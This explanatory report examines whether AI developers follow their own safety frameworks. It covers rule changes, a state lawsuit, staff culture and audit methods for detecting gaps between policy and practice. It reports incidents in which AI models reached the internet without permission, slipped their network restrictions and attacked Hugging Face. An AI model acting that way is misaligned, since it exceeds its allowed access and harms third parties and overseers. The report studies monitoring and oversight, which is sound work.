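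Anthropic kept to its rule, but about a week earlier it had made part of the rule easier to meet. The narrowed security standard no longer required protection against theft by some sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has also reported smaller lapses itself. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to other evaluations. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Some of them would have been very hard for an outsider to detect.

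### When the document moves to meet practice

Suppose the manager of the chemical plant discovers that nobody runs the Monday test of the emergency pump, and so deletes the test from the manual. The manual now matches what the staff do, and the next auditor will find no discrepancy to record, but the plant is no safer than before.

Anthropic made a much larger change of this kind in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

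Competition was one of the stated reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while other companies kept building. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

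Karnofsky's argument should be taken seriously, because a strict rule can distort the measurement it depends on, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. An AI developer that measures its own models has a similar conflict of interest, which worsens as the consequences of a bad result become more severe. The developer can more easily report a high reading if nothing drastic follows from it.

But a threshold without consequences also does less to protect the people it was meant for. Anthropic could instead have reduced the pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would not have solved the problem of competitors who make no such promise, to which the company's first reason is more relevant.

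Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like this one when they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who fund large training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Version 3.0 fits the prediction, but one revision doesn't show that every company will do the same. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are a partial counterexample.

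Rewriting a rule in public is more honest than quietly breaking it. Anthropic made the kind of admission that Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid, and it gave its reasons. People who relied on the old promise at least know that it is gone, whereas people living near a plant with forged pump forms don't know that the plant is breaking its rules.

#### One document for the law and another for the public

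A developer can also keep its ambitious policy and write a second one for the regulator. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remain voluntary, because the law binds it only to the vaguer framework.

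OpenAI has had two safety frameworks since May 2026, the older Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the law. This may explain some confusion in the press. In February, Nolan treated the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but in July she called that framework voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control and attaches safeguards to each tier, so it is not simply a weaker copy of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still got into trouble after writing a separate framework for the law, because it had promised the missing tiers in that framework.

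It is untested whether a developer can choose which of its documents the law will bind. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a detailed voluntary policy might well qualify. The law also bans misleading public statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could break the law even if that policy did not count as a framework.

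### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

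OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. He objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million but provides no other remedy for breaking a framework, which may be why the state turned to older laws.

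SB 53 also fits this kind of incident poorly. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in at another company may not qualify. OpenAI itself has asked legislators to extend the law to require monitoring of models, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

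By 17 November, no court had ruled on the state's claims. The other disputes do not appear to have led to an official finding either, so the judgments below are based on published documents, press reports and the companies' own statements.

### Broken, reinterpreted, changed or kept

| Case | What happened to the rule | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Broken | Whether the framework exempted coding models |
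| OpenAI omits risk tiers (June to September 2026) | Apparently broken | Whether ratings under its other framework are enough |
| Anthropic finishes evaluations late (2024) | Broken in a minor way | Little, since Anthropic reported it |
| OpenAI limits internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Reinterpreted | Whether the original wording was really ambiguous |
| Google updates Deep Think (February 2026) | Kept or reinterpreted | What Google tested, and on which model |
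| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Kept or broken | Whether they were Critical and which safeguards were in place |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Changed | None about the change itself |
| Anthropic activates stricter safeguards (May 2025) | Kept, after a small change | How much the change mattered |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical and pauses work (August and September 2026) | Kept | Whether it should have acted in July |

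The two clearest breaches broke numerical commitments. xAI had set a limit of 50%, and OpenAI had promised a tier from one to three. Rules that depend on words such as "material", or on a capability nobody can measure well, led to disputes that outsiders cannot settle. A developer that wants to avoid accusations therefore has a reason to publish fewer numbers, although numbers are what make a framework useful to readers.

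In the main cases where developers kept their rules, the burden was limited. Anthropic had to add safeguards before a release, and OpenAI's August pauses ended within weeks. The pledge that Anthropic dropped could have stopped its development for as long as adequate safeguards were unavailable. The cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is what one would expect if companies follow their rules until doing so becomes too burdensome.

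The adoption of these frameworks doesn't look purely symbolic, since a framework that existed only for show would not have delayed Astra. But AI developers can rewrite the whole standard when it becomes inconvenient, which an ISO-certified plant can't do.

### Scorecards of companies' promises

Individual disputes attract attention because something may have gone wrong. Two broader assessments score many companies on the same questions.

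In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. They applied a detailed rubric to what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

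The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans.

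Both assessments measure disclosure more than conduct. A company can raise its score by publishing a policy or answering a questionnaire, so OpenAI's 83% does not mean it keeps 83% of its promises. The index's experts considered some test results and incidents, but they could not watch employees decide whether to release a model.

A company's security score can be far from its actual security because the score depends on what the company discloses. Companies have good reasons not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights. One that guards them carefully but discloses nothing would get the same zero as one that leaves them exposed.

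## Safety processes in daily work at AI companies

Published safety frameworks and system cards don't show what an engineer at an AI company does when an alarm goes off on a Saturday. Outsiders learn about this mostly from academic interviews with people in related jobs, from employees who quit, and from one incident that OpenAI had to explain in public.

### Ethicists, product managers and who decides

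Researchers have used decoupling to study technology companies for several years, mainly to ask whether the companies live up to their principles on matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. In 2023, Ali and colleagues published interviews with staff whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* that these ethicists spent a significant amount of time negotiating with product managers for resources, arguing that ethical changes would also improve the product, and trying to get involved earlier in its development.

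For example, an ethicist who wanted to test a recruitment tool for bias might present the test as a way to make the tool more accurate. That argument works only when the ethical choice is also good for the product. These companies employed people to apply their principles, but those people had to bargain for the chance to do so. They thought the product manager, who sets a team's priorities, made the final decision.

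Smith and colleagues asked product managers whether they had this power. They interviewed 25 in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set by senior leaders, rather than gatekeepers who decide what ships. The ethicists were therefore looking to product managers who were themselves looking to executives. The study found that this diffuse sense of responsibility and uncertainty about what responsible AI requires both held people back.

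Product managers could still do some recoupling, or bringing practice back into line with the company's commitments. They could review their own team's work or protect users' data without special support, but audits, adversarial testing and delayed launches needed support from leaders. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the organization had principles. The study used logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the 14 may be a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. If so, a practice found in 10% of teams without such support would be found in about 61% of teams with it, which is about six times the share.

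The survey relies on managers' own descriptions, and managers who like their employer may speak well of both its leaders and its practices. People who only used a chatbot at work could also take part, so some respondents may never have helped build an AI product.

Smith and colleagues cite research that links "ethics washing", or ethics for the sake of reputation, to activities that take few resources and barely affect the business. A sincere employee without support is also limited to such activities. An outsider therefore can't tell from a list of a team's activities whether the company is pretending or whether one conscientious person is doing what she can in a company that doesn't care.

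### What 161 studies add

The broadest evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry. The studies were published up to August 2025 and cover subjects from fairness and privacy to safety.

The review found that awareness has grown, responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, and more companies use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But practitioners often still lack training and support from their organizations, and the tools are poorly adapted to particular products and ways of working. This can lead to means-ends decoupling, for instance when engineers fill in their company's fairness checklist even though it doesn't help them with the medical chatbot they are building.

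Most of these findings depend on what people told researchers. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. The research on ISO certification had the same weakness until a few researchers obtained injury records or re-measured pollution, and nobody seems to have done the equivalent for AI companies. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have good access to the industry but are also part of it.

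### How much carries over to frontier safety

A safety team that tests whether a new model can hack into a power station has a different job from an ethicist who tests a recruitment tool. A product manager can delay the recruitment tool's launch, but frontier safety also covers models that no customer will ever use, so there may be no launch to delay and no product manager to persuade. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group has a central role, and the company put "all governance" of safety under it in an earlier reorganization, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Interviews with ethicists and product managers can't show how such a committee reaches its decisions, or how often executives overrule it.

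Deng and colleagues included "safety" and "red teaming" among their search terms but chose to treat all the subjects together, so it is unclear whether people who test for dangerous capabilities lack training as often as people who test for bias. Their search also ended before California's SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. A frontier safety team can now cite written thresholds and a law, which the ethicists of 2023 mostly could not do.

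The finding about leadership probably carries over best. Stopping a training run costs far more than delaying a feature, so an employee is even less likely to be able to stop a run alone.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

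OpenAI bet early that larger models would be smarter, and it was right. The safety lead who quit argues that this success produced a culture of extreme confidence and "perpetual sprints", in which people expect to solve problems as they come up. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures". He thought that was tolerable for chatbots but not for systems that can act on their own, where one failure might be irreversible.

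In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box. Aviation has enough backups that her mistake doesn't bring down the plane, but he said AI companies don't have that kind of infrastructure yet. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also called for new science, because nobody knows how to ensure that a more capable model will behave well when people aren't watching.

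He wrote that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. He did not say rules are useless, and in the interview he wanted government to make redundancy an expectation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who quoted the essay at length, goes further. He thinks there is "no hope" without a strong safety culture because people determined to get around a rule always can.

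OpenAI's disputed reading of its own rule on internal safeguards gives this claim some support, but the claim is too strong as a general one. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms were far more accurate under the reformed system, without anyone having to change their culture first. Culture probably matters most where no second person can check the answer, which is still the case in much of frontier AI safety.

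Robinson mainly complains that OpenAI takes too little care, not that its staff broke the framework he drafted. If he is right, the company could follow the framework exactly and still be unsafe.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson is neither a data scientist nor a programmer, and that his job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. He is therefore a good witness on how the company prepared its launches, but a weaker one on whether its technical controls worked. The two failures he cited were already public. People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample, like the dissidents in Boiral's interviews about ISO 9000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace of work made this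 next to impossible.

### What his colleagues replied

The replies Zvi collected are useful because some come from current OpenAI employees. One of them, Joshua Achiam, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices that worked a year ago, for the models of 2025, are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. He also described Robinson as sober and said Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. An employee has little to gain from conceding this publicly, so the concession deserves more weight than another resignation would.

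Miles Brundage, a former colleague, agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told him not to regret it, because the approach had been a massive success. Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found out. Brundage answered that people mean very different things by the term. He accepted learning from experience what can't be learned any other way, but objected to companies releasing products with known flaws, because that speeds up shipping without teaching anyone anything.

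Brundage's distinction seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Roon's defence works only if people learn the lesson before a failure that nobody can undo. But neither of them quite described what went wrong in July. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a stricter release policy would not have stopped it.

In its official reply, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI said it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. OpenAI did pause, but after the breach, and Robinson complained that the company deals with problems once they have appeared.

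### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed public account of how an AI company's staff handled a safety problem covers the weeks before the breach. It comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present events favourably, although much of the account is unflattering.

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet in tests where they were not supposed to have access. On Saturday, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the people who responded traced the suspicious activity to the company's own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

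On 4 July, the models' activity caused an outage in an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations then resumed. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for this response did not see the significance of what the models had been doing, although another team had observed some of it more than a month earlier.

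The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and a day later OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find out that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after another alert.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The alert of 27 June probably looks clearer now than it did at the time. Asianet Newsable mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their models. Anyone reviewing even a small share of these has to dismiss most alerts quickly, and will usually be right to do so.

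### Symbolic adoption, drift or a missing procedure

Symbolic adoption explains these events least well. A company that wanted only the appearance of monitoring would not have needed a tool that raised real alerts, or people who traced them over a weekend. Outsiders didn't know about this work, so it earned the company no legitimacy. OpenAI also began stopping evaluations after the alert of 19 July. Still, there may have been a rule for stopping tests that everyone understood managers didn't want anyone to use.

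Drift is more plausible. If models often did things they shouldn't in tests and nothing bad followed, staff may have come to regard such behaviour as normal, as the RAF did with the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The scattered knowledge also resembles Snook's account of northern Iraq, where each group knew only its own part. But drift requires that people once followed the procedure, and there is no public evidence that they did. One team did not pass on what it saw, but that could just as well be because nobody had ever told it whom to inform.

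The best explanation is probably that OpenAI had no suitable procedure, or had one written for a different problem. On 5 July its staff closed the holes, replaced the damaged system and went back to work, as a competent security team would after a break-in. That response makes sense for an outside intruder, but less sense when the intruder is the model under test, because restarting the evaluation gives it another try. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue".

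OpenAI may have had an unusual kind of gap. It had a safety framework, monitoring tools and on-call staff, but it may have lacked written instructions telling the person on duty what to do when a model gets out and who has the authority to stop the test. The equivalent at the chemical plant would be a manual that commits the company to containing every spill, when nobody has told the control room which valve to open.

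The reforms are weak evidence for this explanation. CyberScoop reports a new rule that monitoring must alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, along with restrictions on network access during tests. A company might add such rules because it had none, but organizations also add rules after failing to follow existing ones.

The table lists some facts that would help to decide between the explanations.

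| What to find out | If symbolic adoption | If drift | If no suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions on-call staff had on 27 June | A rule to stop the test, which managers never meant anyone to use | A rule to stop the test, which staff used to follow | No rule, or one for outside attackers only |
| How staff handled earlier alerts of this kind | They never stopped a test | They stopped tests at first, then less and less often | Each person improvised |
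| What the team did with its observation in late May | It filed a report that nobody was expected to read | It skipped a report that had once been routine | It had no one in particular to tell |
| What happened to people who had stopped a test before | Managers discouraged them | Managers supported them at first, then lost interest | Nobody had tried |

OpenAI could answer most of these questions from its own files. Its report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, as the blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains, and METR and Redwood Research's independent investigation examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Outsiders may learn more from the courts, since several state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

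Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that when a model in training got around its internet restrictions in September, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model off as it should have. Nobody is known to have ignored this safeguard, but it didn't work. Knowing whether OpenAI had ever tested the automatic shutoff would show whether the failure was bad luck or neglected maintenance.

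### How AI labs differ from certified plants

Research on certified firms is a useful guide to AI labs only as far as the two are alike, and they differ most in how fast things change. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 lasted eleven years, and a chemical plant may use the same pump for even longer. Inc. Russia summarizes an account by Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025 after a year there. During that year the staff grew from 1,000 to more than 3,000, so at least two-thirds had been there less than a year. He thought growth on this scale broke the company's usual processes. A small team built the coding product Codex in seven weeks. Robinson was among the longest-serving employees when he left, though he had stayed only slightly longer than the three years an ISO certificate is valid.

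Unlike at the chemical plant, where the danger stays much the same and the work drifts away from the manual, a new model at an AI lab can create risks the manual wasn't written for, even if staff work as they did before. Achiam's point about practices that sufficed a year ago describes this problem, which an auditor would miss by checking only whether staff followed their procedures.

Results are also harder to observe at an AI lab. A plant manager can check a pump by starting it and watching the water move. Robinson argues that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after deployment, so a lab can carry out every test it promised and still not know whether the model is safe. However, staff behavior may be easier to observe at a lab than at a plant. A technician who skips a pump test leaves no trace except perhaps a false form. According to French-Owen, OpenAI's employees communicate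 almost entirely through the messaging service Slack, so many of their decisions leave a dated written record, although outsiders don't have access to it.

Staff at AI labs seem to care more about the purpose of their rules than many employees of certified firms do. Boiral met many people who went along with ISO 9000 without believing in it, while several lab employees have resigned over safety. French-Owen thought OpenAI took practical dangers such as biological weapons seriously. Zvi finds a stronger safety culture at Anthropic, especially among its technical staff, although he has also met people there who assume they will manage somehow because they run things better than their competitors. These are the impressions of one former employee and one commentator, and nobody has surveyed the labs' staff on the question.

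This commitment makes purely symbolic adoption harder to sustain, because people who care will notice and may tell a journalist, but it helps less if they have no authority. Smith and colleagues found that leaders made the difference, and the evidence about OpenAI's leaders is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the departure of safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit much of "this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". He may have meant a school of thought rather than safety procedures. More direct evidence comes from an Atlantic article, summarized in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which reported that the company's board learned of a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols before Altman's brief removal in 2023. But OpenAI also held back Astra under Altman,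 at considerable cost.

The people who know a procedure best can also leave or move. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary of press reports in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work might bring safety closer to the engineers, but it might also leave each team thinking that another is responsible for it, as the product managers described.

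The labs' procedures are young. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is about three years old, roughly as old as the rules for flights over northern Iraq were when the helicopters were shot down, and Anthropic has rewritten it since. Habits have had little time to erode these procedures. A new procedure is more likely to have gaps that nobody has found yet. Airlines and nuclear operators found many of the gaps in their own procedures through accidents over decades, which is why Robinson wants AI companies to hire people from those industries.

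They could probably have helped in June, since they routinely decide in advance who may stop a dangerous test. But aviation's safety processes have failed too. The organizations behind the Nimrod aircraft's safety case each relied on the others, so the extra layers made everyone feel safer than they were. An AI lab that copies aviation's redundancy will also need people whose job is to find out whether each layer still works.

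## How the gap can be detected and closed

To find out whether a safeguard still works, an auditor has to compare its records with evidence that the people who wrote them couldn't easily arrange, such as a meter reading, a computer timestamp or what staff do on an ordinary workday. Each comparison detects some kinds of gap better than others.

### Comparing the record with the work

The most thorough check is to follow a few decisions from start to finish. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a walkthrough in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A reviewer watches the work pass from one step to the next and notes who is responsible for each step.

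Auditors can detect the gap by tracing from records to events and from events to records. If an auditor at the chemical plant starts from a pump form and looks for the matching hours on the pump's meter, she will find tests that never happened. If she starts from last month's spill alarms and looks for the reports, she will find events that nobody recorded. Both are policy-practice decoupling. Tracing can also uncover a missing procedure, when nobody can tell her who takes the next step. A reviewer at OpenAI could trace the monitoring alert of 27 June 2026 in this way.

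Time stamps are easier to check. If the plant's computer shows that someone saved 26 weekly forms on one afternoon, two days before the audit, the forms are at best reconstructions. The pattern may also help distinguish drift from symbolic adoption. Drift would probably produce prompt records at first and then growing delays, while a symbolic adopter's records would bunch up before every audit from the first year on. Odd time stamps can have an innocent explanation, such as a technician who keeps readings in a notebook and types them up later, so they are a reason to ask questions. At an AI lab, the most useful comparison is between the date of a risk assessment and the date of the decision it was for. An assessment finished a week after a model's release can't have influenced the release.

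The people who do a task usually know how it differs from the manual, but whether they tell an auditor depends largely on the question. An auditor who asks "What did you do last Monday?" is more likely to learn what happens than one who asks "Do you test the pump every week?", which is easier to answer from the manual. Such conversations are the best way to find drift, especially if the auditor talks to the technician and her supervisor separately. They can also reveal means-ends decoupling. For example, the technician may have known for years that a test with the outlet valve closed proves nothing, but had no one to tell.

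Staff normally have weeks to prepare for an inspection. An unannounced visit removes that time and reveals rules that people follow only when they expect an inspector. It won't expose a useless test, such as one run with the valve closed, unless the inspector asks to see water come out.

It also helps to ask when the procedure last stopped or delayed anything. Suppose pumps of a certain type fail about 2% of their tests, and the plant's records show 200 passes in a row. If the tests were being run and could detect faults, a streak that long would have only about a 2% chance, so either nobody is running the test or the test can't detect a fault. Asking this can reveal both policy-practice and means-ends decoupling, but it doesn't tell them apart. It works less well for rare faults, because 200 straight passes are likely if the pumps fail only one test in a thousand.

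The answer can also be misleading when staff fix problems early. For example, a release review at an AI lab might never block a model because engineers fix the obvious faults beforehand. The reviewer should therefore ask what people changed because they knew the review was coming, and look for those changes in the records.

### How many records to check

Most audits rely on samples. If a share p of the records hides a breach and the auditor draws n of them at random, her chance of drawing at least one faulty record is

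1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of records are faulty, an auditor who draws 60 at random has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of including at least one faulty record. If the plant has notice of the visit and staff repair four in five of the faulty records, only 1% are still faulty, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The auditor would need to draw about 300 records to get back to 95%.

These figures assume that she recognizes every faulty record she draws. The table also shows what happens if she recognizes only half of them.

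| Faulty records on file | Faulty records she recognizes | Chance that a sample of 60 exposes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 78% |
| 1%, after repairs | All | 45% |
| 1%, after repairs | Half | 26% |

If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 60 records, almost 5% of all the records could still be faulty. The formula doesn't work if the plant chooses which records she sees, or if the faults all come from a night shift she didn't sample. It also counts only false records, so no sample size will reveal a useless test that was recorded accurately.

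AI labs release few enough models that a reviewer could examine every release decision, but their monitoring systems may raise thousands of alerts. If one in every thousand alerts was a serious one that staff wrongly dismissed, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding such a mistake. She would do better to start with the alerts that could have had the worst consequences.

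### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

The paper distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk. A compliance review therefore covers policy-practice decoupling but not means-ends decoupling. xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty, for example, would fall under an adequacy review.

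#### Who reviews and what they see

No existing type of firm is an obvious choice for compliance reviews. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and handling secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, according to the paper, had never done a compliance review. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security firms and law firms all rate low on at least one of the paper's five criteria. The paper therefore suggests combinations, such as an accounting firm with an evaluation firm as its subcontractor, but warns that this can make it unclear who is accountable, which was one of the problems with the Nimrod safety case.

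The paper sorts the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents, internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews, message threads, meetings and walkthroughs, show how people work. Technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and the models themselves.

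Most checks that expose a gap require access to the operational and technical tiers, which also contain the most confidential material. Developers have some reason to be careful with it. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. The paper recommends precautions from other sensitive industries, such as secure reading rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens.

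#### How they rate compliance

The simplest method is to grade the organization on each commitment in the framework as written, using grades such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. This requires few resources and is easy for outsiders to understand, but reviewers have to rely heavily on their own judgment when commitments are vague.

The reviewer can instead use a control framework, which breaks each commitment into specific, verifiable measures. In the paper's invented example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor it, maintaining an escalation procedure for on-call engineers, and reviewing the possible threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one "yes" or "no". This gives clearer answers, but a quarterly meeting would still earn a "yes"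 even if nobody there had read the safety case. The controls can therefore become a formality unless the reviewer also checks what the meetings changed.

A third method grades the maturity of each process from one to five, often with level three as the target. At level one, for instance, a company makes little or no attempt to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities, and at level three it forecasts this consistently and uses the forecasts in decisions. The authors think such grading probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

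#### False assurance and silence

A reviewer may declare a company compliant when it isn't. Homewood and colleagues attribute this mainly to incentives, because reviewers want to keep large clients and may also sell them other services. Reviewers' concern for their reputation counteracts these incentives. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who sell the company nothing else, but the company would still choose its own reviewer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

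Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or have a financial stake in a release that the review could delay. Companies have a legal reason to prefer silence, since a review showing that they knew about a danger and didn't respond could help prove negligence in court. If staff know that reviewers will read their messages, they may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, which would also make the time stamps and message threads less useful. The authors suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers.

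Timing also affects the result. Regular reviews encourage "review-time behavior", the paper's term for how staff at certified firms act in the weeks before an audit. Tying reviews to events, such as a planned release, makes this behavior useful because people are then most careful when the risk is highest.

For companies that want to start small, the paper describes a "minimalist" review. An accounting firm reads structural documents whenever the company chooses to invite it, and the company announces that the review took place, but no decisions have to wait for the findings. The paper acknowledges that structural documents alone may not reveal compliance gaps or drift. Such a review would resemble the weakest kind of certification audit, and announcing it could easily improve the company's legitimacy more than its safety. The more ambitious version adds staff interviews and procedural documents,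 takes place every year, and makes some decisions wait until the company complies in a few key areas.

All of this is a proposal. The evidence for it comes from audits in other industries, and the paper doesn't report on a completed compliance review of any AI safety framework.

### Anthropic's reporting channel and outside reviews

Anthropic has adopted several of these measures. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one of the available recipients is an executive outside the reporting line of the officer in charge of the policy. The company must investigate each report and update its board every quarter.

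Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards it has in place. It promises to keep its practice consistent with the report or to track and report noteworthy deviations. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions. This is an easy way to look for decoupling, since many of those employees do the work the report describes and can see where it is wrong, but it works only if they are willing to point out the errors.

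Outsiders can't tell how well the reporting channel works. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing at AI companies, welcomed the publication but called such policies "statements – not action". It wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. These figures would help, although a lack of reports could mean either that staff see no breaches or that they are afraid to report them.

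About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The company says the review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", and it doesn't promise to publish the result. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the reviewer must first work out which one applied on a given day.

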